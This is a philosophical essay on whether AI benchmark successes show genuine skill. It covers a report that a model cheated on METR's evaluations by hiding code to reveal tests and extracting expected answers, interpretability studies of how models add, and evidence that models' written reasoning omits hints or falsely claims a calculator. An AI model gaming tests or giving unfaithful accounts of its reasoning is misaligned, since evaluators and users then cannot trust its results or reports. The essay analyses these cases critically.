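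Those numbers mean that some of the successes were on broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. The more cautious of OpenAI's two reviews found 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The human reviewers found 249, which would raise the minimum to 105. The model may have passed some of these by good programming, but we can't determine which from the score alone.

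### Cheating on the test

A model can also get the right result by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol hid code in its provisional answers to reveal the tests it would face. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

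METR was trying to measure Sol's *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually on more of the shorter ones.

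Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take 16 hours or longer, so the two higher estimates lie far beyond most of the data. How cheating is counted also affects how Sol compares with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had earlier put at 16 hours or more. Sol looks weaker if cheating counts as failure and may look far stronger if it counts as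 success.

The thesis about competence gives us a reason not to treat the highest figure as a measure of skill at software. When Sol copies an expected answer from hidden source code, it would presumably have submitted a wrong answer if the testers had left one there. It isn't responding to what makes a program work, so its success doesn't show skill at programming. It may well show skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which matters for security.

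The line between cheating and skill depends on the task. A programmer at work may look up existing code, and this is cheating only if the task forbids it. So METR has to state the rules before it can decide which successes count. But a program that only passes the tests would be useless to someone who needs it to work in other cases too.

However, the thesis doesn't imply that cheating should count as failure. It describes what a success must be like to show skill, and a run that doesn't show skill doesn't necessarily show a lack of it. A student who copies an answer might have been able to work it out. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring how often Sol completes a task within the rules, but it may underestimate what Sol could do if it didn't cheat.

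### Why discarding the runs may not help

If a cheating run is not an attempt at the task, Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard it. Discarding these runs gives the figure of 71 hours, but it also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

Discarding runs also assumes that the remaining tasks are typical of the ones where the model cheated. This is false if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly. Suppose a model could solve 40 of 100 long tasks honestly, but it cheats successfully on 50 and makes an honest attempt at the other 50. The results depend on which tasks it cheats on.

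| Where it cheats | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on tasks it can't do | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Equally on both kinds | 20 | 30 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Mostly on tasks it can do | 5 | 45 | 5% | 10% | 55% |

The true success rate is 40% in every case. Discarding the runs with cheating gives that figure only if the model is equally likely to cheat whether or not it can do the task. If it cheats only on tasks it can't do, discarding those runs doubles its apparent success rate, and METR's usual rule gives the right answer. The true rate is always at least the figure from METR's rule and at most the figure from counting cheating as success. Sol's 11.3 hours is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of its ability, though a rather uncertain one, with an interval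 of 5 to 40 hours.

METR doesn't report whether Sol could have solved the tasks on which it cheated. A model might look for a loophole only after trying to solve a task and getting stuck, and discarding that run would throw away good evidence that the model couldn't do the task. But a model might also cheat on an easy task because the loophole is quicker.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the time horizon itself offers little support for it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

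The testers could find out more directly by repairing the loopholes and giving Sol the same tasks again. METR thinks the prompt and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so the testers could try clearer instructions too. If Sol then solved a task honestly, it would be wrong to count its earlier cheating as evidence that it lacked the ability. If it kept failing under several prompts, they would have good reason to count the earlier run as a failure.

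## Looking inside the system and asking for its reasons

Even if Sol solved a repaired task honestly, we wouldn't know how it had reached its answer, and whether a success shows competence depends on what explains it. For example, a model that had stored the sums of all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 would give the same answers as a model that added the numbers, however a tester changed the wording or the numbers within that range.

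In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give a practical reason to look beyond a model's record. A doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. The model may have scored 95% on a benchmark, but partly by using shortcuts that fail on unusual cases. She could consider only its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know how the model produced its answer. Few doctors could examine that process themselves, though researchers have begun to do so for simple tasks such as addition.

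### Finding and altering what is inside

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn revises these lists, and the model uses the final result to score every possible next token. Many of the revisions come from small units called *neurons*, each of which responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others.

Researchers can train a simple program, called a *probe*, to read a piece of information, such as the sum of two numbers, from these lists. If the probe works, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. To find out, they have to change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes. *Ablation* switches a part off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. *Patching* replaces the part's output with the output it gave for a different question.

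For example, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's internal values for "21 + 17 =" (answer 38). They then ran the model on "226 − 68 =" (answer 158) twice, first normally and then with one part's values replaced by the recorded ones. If the replacement made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that part mattered to the answer. Opening a window in Temp's room would be the same kind of test.

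### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a *replacement model* that imitates the original. It uses 30 million *features* that are easier to label, such as "this number ends in 6". The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a given question, then tested the resulting hypothesis by altering the original model.

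When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One approximated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a result near 92. The other found the last digit: a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the routes gave 95.

A rough guess can contribute to an exact answer because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. If the estimate is off by less than five, only one of them is close enough to be the sum. The nearest to 92 are 85 and 95, which are seven and three away, so the method picks 95. It always gives the right answer when the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than five.

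The same last-digit feature was active in texts that didn't look like arithmetic. In one list of references, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplied the last digit. A stored answer to "36 + 59" would not explain this change.

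Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The intervention is strong evidence that the last-digit route exists, but Claude may have other routes that the researchers didn't see.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined four models that anyone can download, mainly Llama3-8B. They gave the models addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, and used patching to find the *circuit* for arithmetic, the smallest set of parts that does the calculation.

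To check the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. The *faithfulness* of the circuit is

(score with only the circuit − score with nothing intact) / (score of the whole model − score with nothing intact).

If the whole model scored 1, the circuit alone 0.98 and a model with every part averaged out 0.5, the faithfulness would be (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. The circuits in Llama3-8B also averaged 0.96 across the four operations. This figure covers only problems the model answered correctly, which suits the thesis because the thesis is about successes.

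Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. For example, one became active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range, while others responded when the first number was even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

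Several rules can together pick out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 130 to 165, and a third favours answers ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three. The rules' contributions add up, so the system may still answer correctly if it loses one of them. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Switching off the neurons that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

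The researchers also looked at why the model sometimes gets a sum wrong. On average, more rules applied to those problems than to the ones it got right, though the researchers had suspected that too few did. But in total, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support. Some neurons failed to respond when they should have, and others boosted the correct number too little.

The label "heuristic" may partly reflect the researchers' own choices, because they drew up the list of patterns by looking at what the neurons did. They acknowledge this, and also point out that Llama3-8B reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't go through the digits one by one as a child does. A model that read separate digits might have learned something closer to the schoolbook method.

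### The same adder for months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) suggests that arithmetic in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B is more orderly than a bag of heuristics. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Counting around a circle of twelve months had seemed more likely, because the model represents the months in a circle.

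They tested this by patching. When they copied the internal values for "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the values for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month.

Only 28 neurons in one layer made most of its contribution to addition, and they included nearly all the neurons that were important for months, weekdays and hours. Switching off these 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off every other neuron in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

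Each group of neurons tracks the sum's position in a cycle of a certain length, such as 2, 5, 10 or 20. For 18 + 4 = 22, the group for 2 indicates an even number, and the groups for 5, 10 and 20 each indicate a remainder of 2. The longer cycles narrow down the size of the number, and the shorter ones help to rule out its neighbours. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model gave more weight to answers that were off by one.

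A neuron that responds to even sums would also fit Nikankin and colleagues' idea of a heuristic, so the two studies may be describing much the same mechanism. The researchers disagree mainly about whether its parts are coordinated enough to count as one method. Feucht and colleagues have the stronger evidence for coordination, since they could set the whole group to a new sum and predict the month the model would name. But they studied one model, and warn that other models may work differently.

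Their experiments also show that a model can perform a step competently and still give a wrong answer. The model often goes wrong on questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" When the researchers copied the internal values for such wrongly answered questions into addition problems, 63% of the attempts produced the correct sum, which in this example is 30 (10 + 20). So the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month, an error that a tester who saw only the month would have blamed on its addition.

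### Does this count as responding to the numbers?

When Claude was asked for 36 + 59, it answered 95 because of the numbers' last digits and sizes. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum, so they are not a proxy like the wear on Kevin's vases. The sizes of the numbers determine roughly how big the sum is. Changing Claude's representation of these facts changes its answer to match. If Claude had answered 95 because its last user had liked that number, its success would have shown no skill at arithmetic.

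The thesis also doesn't require the method to be the one taught in school. Children memorise the sums of single digits too, and someone adding 36 and 59 in her head may add 60 to 36 and subtract one instead of carrying the one.

*Epistemic Reasons II* argues that treating something as a reason doesn't require the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat a mouse as prey without the concept of prey. On this view, a neuron wouldn't need to grasp that 6 and 9 are a *reason* to expect a 5 in order to treat them as one. The paper takes treating one thing as a reason for another to be a competence to conform to a pattern of thought, and even a bad pattern counts. So conforming to a pattern isn't enough, because the pattern also has to be a good one for adding.

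The more serious objection is that the pattern works only for small numbers. A person who has learned to carry can add two thirty-digit numbers on paper, because the same few steps work for any length. An estimate and a last digit are enough to identify only much smaller sums. Claude's estimate of 92 was about 3% too low. With a sum of 950, an error of up to 3% would leave five or six candidates with the right last digit, and a model would need finer estimates or more digits to choose among them.

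*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cites strong evidence that carries are difficult even for the most advanced models. Since addition can't be done without carries, it asks whether the addition circuits found so far explain what the models do or are only incidental. This seems too quick as a criticism of the Claude study, because a good enough estimate accounts for the carry without a separate computation. In 36 + 59, the estimate of 92 already puts the sum in the nineties rather than the eighties. But the warning is fair for longer sums.

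This kind of program can learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on suitably formatted multiplication problems forms an explicit representation of the carry. The paper suggests that large models haven't done so because their training data never required it.

So the answer depends on which ability we claim the model has. The evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku fits the claim that it can add two-digit numbers, and its success on 36 + 59 seems to manifest that ability. Saying simply that it can add suggests a method that works for numbers of any length, and neither this success nor the mechanism behind it supports that. This is similar to the case of Dev, the tennis player who read serves from the toss alone, although a toss can be misleading in a way that the numbers in a sum can't.

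A bag of rules also makes it harder to say what explains a success. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, with each day's jurors reading the notes on the table and adding their own. Some jurors reason well and others just count how often a name comes up, yet the jury has to return one verdict. Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands something when sound mechanisms reliably process it and control the output. This fits the thesis quite closely. If a sound mechanism and an unsound one both favour the right answer, researchers can switch off each in turn, but the result may be unclear because either might have been enough to produce that answer.

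### Asking Claude how it did it

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced its answer to this version of the question and found the same approximate and last-digit features, with no sign of the schoolbook method.

They attribute this to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition from its training text, which is full of people describing how to carry the one. The features that do the adding developed because they helped the model predict numbers, and nothing in that process required the explanations to match them.

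An explanation given after an answer can't have helped to produce it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may help produce the answer, because the model reads each step when it produces the next. Whether it does so varies from case to case, as Lindsey and colleagues found in three examples.

In the first case, Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, and it did so by taking the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and it seems to have guessed. In the third, it had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user had said that he got 4 by hand. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, Claude's reasoning consistently ended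 at the new number. In the square root problem, a wrong suggestion made Claude hesitate but didn't change its answer.

The third example could have been caught just by changing the suggestion, without looking inside the system. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach on a large scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

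At these rates, a tester can't rule out a hint by reading the reasoning. Suppose 100 of Claude's correct answers came from hints and another 100 from knowing the subject. If the tester discards the 25 answers whose reasoning mentions a hint, 75 of the remaining 175 (43%) will still have come from hints.

But written reasoning is sometimes revealing. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter `edit_only`. A tester learns something important when a model's reasoning includes a hint or a remembered answer, but much less when it includes neither.

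*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that some studies from 2026 found many of the tokens in a model's reasoning unnecessary for its final answer, though this is less true of difficult problems. This fits the idea that a model may settle an easy question almost at once and then go on writing. Even if a model needs all of its written reasoning to solve a hard problem, that reasoning may still leave out something that led to the answer. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder set of questions.

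An old philosophical example shows what may be wrong when the reasoning is good but something else settles the answer. *Epistemic Reasons II* recounts Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer whose client faces eight murder charges. The lawyer comes to believe from a card reading that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds that it proves this, but without his faith in the cards, his emotions would have kept him from accepting it. Lehrer thinks the lawyer knows, because of the evidence, that his client is innocent of that charge. Many philosophers disagree because the lawyer's faith in the cards sustains his belief.

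Whoever is right about the lawyer's belief, we can judge his argument as a separate performance. If the argument is good and he constructed it himself, it shows skill at handling evidence. Similarly, a model that takes an answer from a hint and then writes a correct proof of it has shown some skill at proofs, although its choice of answer showed none. A few plausible sentences in support of option C are much easier to produce, so they show less skill.

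### People give false reasons too

Anthropic remarks that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

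Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. One solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually made a cord swing. Many then found the solution within a minute, but fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had given them the idea.

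Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such experiments often don't observe what influenced them, and instead give whatever reason their culture considers plausible. A shopper explains her choice of stockings by saying they looked well made, because that is the usual sort of reason for choosing them. Lindsey and colleagues give a very similar explanation of why Claude described carrying the one.

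The shoppers and Maier's subjects both gave false explanations of what they did, but Maier's subjects seem more skilled. The shoppers' choices followed the stockings' position, which has nothing to do with quality, so they showed no skill at judging stockings. Maier's subjects had help, but they still had to see that a cord could be made into a pendulum and swung within reach. Billy the cyclist is also still skilled even though he is wrong about how he turns.

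Queloz and Beckmann think that false or missing explanations are even weaker evidence about skill in language models than in people. A person who understands an engine can usually explain it, repair it and predict how it will fail, so "if you can't explain it, you don't really understand it" is a reasonable rule for people. In a language model, separate mechanisms may produce each of these abilities, so failure at one is a poor guide to the others. For the same reason, a model that explains carrying very well may be bad at adding. Testers can measure both abilities in a particular model to see whether it has one without the other.

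A false explanation does leave the tester with less evidence. Ryle counted a marksman's explanations of his shots as part of the evidence for his skill, but they are good evidence only if an unskilled man would be unlikely to give the same ones. A model that had memorised the sum of 36 and 59 would probably also describe carrying the one. Since a model is almost as likely to give that description whether it added or remembered, the description should hardly change our opinion. To show that Claude had not added the numbers, someone would need evidence that its answer didn't depend on them, and the experiment with the last-digit feature is evidence that its answer did depend on them.

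## Choosing what to attribute to an AI system

A sceptic can agree that Claude answered 95 because of the last digits and sizes of 36 and 59, and still deny that Claude showed any skill. She can argue that showing a skill means responding to reasons, that only agents respond to reasons, and that AI systems aren't agents. If she is right, an experiment on a model's inputs or neurons could show that the model has a skill only if it also showed that the model is an agent.

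Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends much of this. He argues that a learned mapping from inputs to probable outputs fully characterises how a language model works. People can judge its outputs by norms, but he denies that reasons guide the outputs or that the model owns them as commitments. Selecting the next token partly at random adds variety, but he doesn't think it amounts to choice. *Agency and Architectural Limits* makes the broader claim, in its subtitle, that optimisation-based systems cannot respond to norms.

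Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which plausibly requires more than skill does. Adding two numbers doesn't require the kind of commitment that makes someone answerable for breaking a promise. His claim about reasons is relevant to skill, but the point about mappings doesn't establish it, because a table of stored sums and a working adder could have the same mapping.

### What "responding to reasons" means

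The sceptic's argument uses "responding to reasons" twice. The phrase can mean either that the performer's own capacities track what matters for doing the task well, or that the performer acts on those considerations as its own reasons.

Skill does seem to require tracking, but things that aren't agents can track too. Harding and Sharadin report a list of ordinary ability claims that the philosopher Simon Kittle collected in 2023. It includes claims that the human visual system can work out an object's colour in any lighting, that certain enzymes can't digest fibrous proteins, that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction, and that physicists hoped the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider would be able to detect the Higgs boson.

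The asteroid example shows that something can have an ability without being an agent, but it doesn't help with skill, because an asteroid that misses the Earth hasn't done anything badly. The visual system is a much better example. White paper looks white at noon and by candlelight, although the light reaching the eye is different. The system responds to the paper's surface and discounts the lighting, though it gets the colour wrong under some coloured lamps. When it succeeds, it does so by tracking the right consideration, even though it isn't itself an agent.

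If the sceptic means acting for reasons of one's own, it is more plausible that only agents can do this, but doubtful that skill requires it. Dreyfus denied that absorbed experts act for reasons at all, and Sylvan and Sosa think that competence comes before having reasons. The argument works only if both premises are true on the same meaning, and neither of these meanings clearly makes them both true.

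### Aims that nobody intends

Sosa's account covers both intentional and functional aims, which offers a reply to the sceptic, who might say that nothing counts as a success unless someone was aiming at it. Sosa told Marshall that aims "can be functional rather than intentional". In a considered judgement we try to get the answer right, but our perceptual systems aim to represent our surroundings accurately without our intending them to.

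A language model's functional aim isn't obvious. Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, argues that the aim is to reproduce the patterns of language in the training data, and that the model's limited accuracy is a by-product. A correct sum would then be rather like the thump of a heart, which is a by-product of pumping blood. But he also discusses Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's proposal, which traces an AI system's function to what its designers meant it to do or to its history of success and use. If developers reward a model for correct sums, and people keep using it because its sums are correct, adding would be one of its functions on either basis. Two models that both predict tokens could therefore have different functional aims.

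Philosophers also disagree about how goals explain behaviour. Donald Davidson held that such explanations work by identifying a belief and a desire that caused the action. On his view, a system without beliefs and desires has no goals that could explain what it does. Harding and Sharadin contrast this with Scott Sehon's view that a goal explains behaviour to the extent that the behaviour makes sense in light of it, both in the actual situation and in similar ones. They say their own test, which changes the numbers in a sum and then its wording, keeps the spirit of Sehon's proposal.

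Sehon's view would let a tester attribute a goal without first finding a mental state. But he calls it an "agent construction" account, which suggests that anything whose behaviour fits a goal well enough is to that extent an agent. If so, attributing a goal to an AI system also means attributing some degree of agency to it, which makes it harder for the sceptic to deny that AI systems are agents.

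### Are AI systems agents?

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) counts an AI system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals. He treats this as essentially equivalent to the system adapting its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals.

One description can fit a system when the other doesn't. Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves may be to say that it wants to protect its queen, but the program can't do anything except play chess. Language models, by contrast, can take on many kinds of tasks, but Ward notes that irrelevant features of a prompt may change what they do. He finds the evidence about current systems inconclusive.

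Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They point out that people who watched a film of moving triangles saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. So if it feels natural to say that an AI system "wants" something, that may reflect our habits more than the system. They find no strong evidence that current systems have the agency people attribute to them, and suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people determine its objectives. Having its objectives set by people doesn't rule out skill in a system, since a marksman can be skilled even when someone else chooses the target.

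It also matters which system we are discussing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes *language agents*, programs built around a language model, such as the characters that Park and colleagues created for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character observes, reflects and plans. The program stores beliefs and desires, and uses the language model to turn them into a plan. This looks much like Davidson's picture of action, although a sceptic can deny that a line of text labelled "desire" is a desire. Even if the whole program is an agent, the language model inside it may not be.

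Some philosophers argue that current models already respond to reasons in the stronger sense. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses a weak standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets this standard if it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently, and would do so, in at least one other situation. The paper suggests that current language models arguably show some of this responsiveness, since they couldn't handle demanding conversations without tracking what users want and why. It then asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own.

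That last step needs more support. A program that handles returns for a shop may track why customers send back their coats, but this doesn't give the program any reasons of its own. The standard is also too weak for skill. Cunningham's Lucy, who kept a promise only because it would also be fun, responds to some reasons in some situations, but a skilled performer has to respond much more regularly.

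*Artificial Persons* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that leading models can pick out the morally relevant features of new cases, and that their judgements vary less with the framing than those of typical people. It also argues that if we can tell when a system *isn't* acting from a given reason, we can probably tell when it is. But it is harder to show that a system is acting from a reason than to show that it isn't. If Kevin's verdict stays the same whatever the glaze looks like, he isn't going by the glaze. To show that an expert is going by the glaze, we also have to rule out the other features that usually accompany it.

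Moral questions are especially difficult in this respect. Freire and colleagues discuss the familiar difficulty of telling reasoning from reproduced training data, which Julia Haas and her co-authors call the *facsimile problem*. The problem would remain even if everyone agreed that the system was an agent.

### What a clock lacks

Ryle had a different reason for refusing to call machines intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but he thought that to be intelligent one has "to regulate one's actions and not merely to be well-regulated". In his account, a careful or skilful person is ready to notice and correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from other people's example, and a clock that runs slow does none of these things.

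Testers can look for this readiness in an AI system. A language model may catch a slip while writing out a calculation, and may copy a method from an example in the prompt. But its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so correcting a mistake today won't make it better at sums tomorrow unless another program saves the correction or its developers train it again. Ryle's contrast therefore gives us some reason to call a model skilled if it checks and corrects its work, and less reason if it only produces correct answers.

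Miracchi (2019), in *A competence framework for artificial intelligence research*, asks what it would take to build an artificial agent that has a mind in the same sense as humans and animals. She contrasts this project with most earlier AI research, which focused on tools and applications. She describes what an agent does separately from the underlying computation, and then asks how that computation could give rise to the agent's activity. For example, an antelope watches for predators with its eyes and body, in a place where there may be lions. Her method doesn't assume from the start that this watching is identical to some computation in the antelope's brain.

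Miracchi also distinguishes an agent's own purposes from other kinds of function. A bird may sing on purpose without any idea that singing attracts mates, so attracting mates needn't be one of its purposes. Similarly, a model's function may be to produce correct sums even if the model isn't trying to do so. So although Sosa's functional aims let us assess the model's answers as successes or failures, they don't show that the model has purposes of its own.

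The 28 neurons that did most of the adding in Llama-3.1-8B help to explain how the model gets sums right, which someone judging its competence at addition needs to know. But on Miracchi's approach, finding these neurons would still leave open whether the model has a mind.

### The virtues of a knife

Ohlhorst uses the older word "virtue" for any excellent disposition, including the sharpness of a knife. *Reliabilist* virtues reliably produce something good, such as true beliefs. *Responsibilist* virtues, such as intellectual humility, also require good motivation. He compares the virtues of current AI systems to those of a knife, not a knight. He thinks these systems have some reliabilist virtues but doubts that many have responsibilist ones.

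Ohlhorst illustrates the limits of such virtues with IBM's Watson, a system for diagnosing cancer from clinical data. If someone gave it black and white photographs of the Teletubbies, it might return an arbitrary diagnosis, because it isn't sensitive to its own limitations. He concludes that we should trust existing AI systems only within particular domains.

Ohlhorst thinks Sosa's account of competence suits these systems best, partly because it allows for *auxiliary* competences, which help other competences work well. Curiosity, for example, may lead someone to climb a mountain from which she can see more, though it doesn't itself produce true beliefs. His example for AI is a plug-in that makes ChatGPT check its answer against Wikipedia before giving it. This check can improve ChatGPT's accuracy even if ChatGPT doesn't care about the truth.

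Knowing when not to answer seems to be another competence of this kind. Sosa gives the example of Diana, a huntress who has to choose her shots. Even if superb archery lets her hit a distant animal in the dark, she chose a bad shot, and a better hunter would have waited. She could also be too cautious, since an archer who shoots only at targets a foot away is very reliable but not impressive. Similarly, a diagnostic system should decline to diagnose the Teletubbies but not most of its patients.

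Ohlhorst says that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bing and Bard aren't sensitive to their own mistakes. This seems too sweeping even for models of that period, since Ward cites studies from 2022 and 2023 in which language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly and could identify unanswerable ones. Ohlhorst also claims that machine learning models can't plan or really solve problems, which is hard to reconcile with the long software tasks that METR has since given to newer models.

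### Four verdicts

Someone who has tested an AI system can therefore say several things about it without first deciding whether it has a mind.

| Verdict | What it requires | What evidence supports it | What it lets us predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable output | Correct results often enough in stated conditions, by any route | A score on a representative sample of cases | Similar results while the cases and conditions stay much the same |
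| Capability | Reliable success when the system attempts the task, under at least one set of conditions | Relevant and irrelevant changes to the input, under several prompts | Success when the conditions get the system to attempt the task |
| Skill | A trained competence whose successes come from tracking the right considerations | Cases where proxies fail, and experiments on the system's internal states | Success in new conditions where the same considerations matter, and where failures are likely |
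| Achievement that earns credit | A particular success that manifests skill and, for moral praise, responsible agency | Evidence of what produced that success, and separate evidence of agency | Little about the next attempt, though it may show who deserves the credit |

These verdicts don't form a simple ranking in which each one implies those below it. Temp's temperature reports were perfectly reliable, but he had no skill at judging temperature. Barney's correct judgment about the one real barn seemed to manifest his competence, although most of his judgments in that district were wrong.

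Capability and skill are the easiest to confuse, because Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability tries to exclude coincidence. But it allows abilities confined to one setting, such as Kevin's ability at the auctioneer's. To claim a skill at the task in general, we need evidence that the system's method would work on unfamiliar cases. Training has produced nearly everything a language model can do, so the requirement that a skill be acquired rules out very little, and most of the effort goes into finding out what the model tracks.

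Crediting an AI system can also mean either attributing a success to its competence or praising it as we would praise a person. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its programmers could not have found all its winning moves themselves. It is natural to credit those moves to the program's competence, much as Sosa credits a shot to an archer's. Keshet's objections are much stronger against praising the program as we would praise a person.

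### How the purpose determines the verdict

Which of these verdicts someone needs depends on what she is going to do with it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations and is right on 83% of a test. EQUATION calculates the distance as

distance = ½ × *g* × time²,

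where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and is right on only 76%. They imagine one scientist who says that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scored higher, and another who prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues say that the answer depends on whether understanding consists in performance or in what is inside the system. Someone who just wants predictions for times in the table should use LOOK-UP. But if the table stops at three seconds and she needs the distance for 3.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry, while EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 3.5², or about 60 metres. On the Moon, EQUATION would need only a new value for *g*, but LOOK-UP would need a new table.

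Suppose LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the times in its table and on none of the others, while EQUATION is right on 76% of both. If a proportion *p* of the cases are missing from the table, LOOK-UP's overall success rate is 0.83 × (1 − *p*), which falls to 76% when *p* = 1 − 0.76/0.83, or about 8%. So EQUATION is the better choice, despite its lower score, if more than about one case in twelve is missing from the table.

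Anyone who will rely on a system in new conditions therefore needs evidence that it succeeds for the right reasons. The doctor with a puzzling patient would want to know that the system responds to signs of the disease rather than to which hospital took the scan. She would also want it to decline cases outside its competence.

Priorities differ for harmful abilities because, as Harding and Sharadin note, a single success may be enough to cause concern. How the model succeeded may not matter either. Working bomb instructions that a model repeats from its training data are as dangerous as instructions it worked out itself.

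A low success rate can also be enough to do harm. Suppose a model's phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords, each have a one in a thousand chance of working. That would be a poor result in a test of persuasive skill. But if a criminal sends 5,000 of them and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

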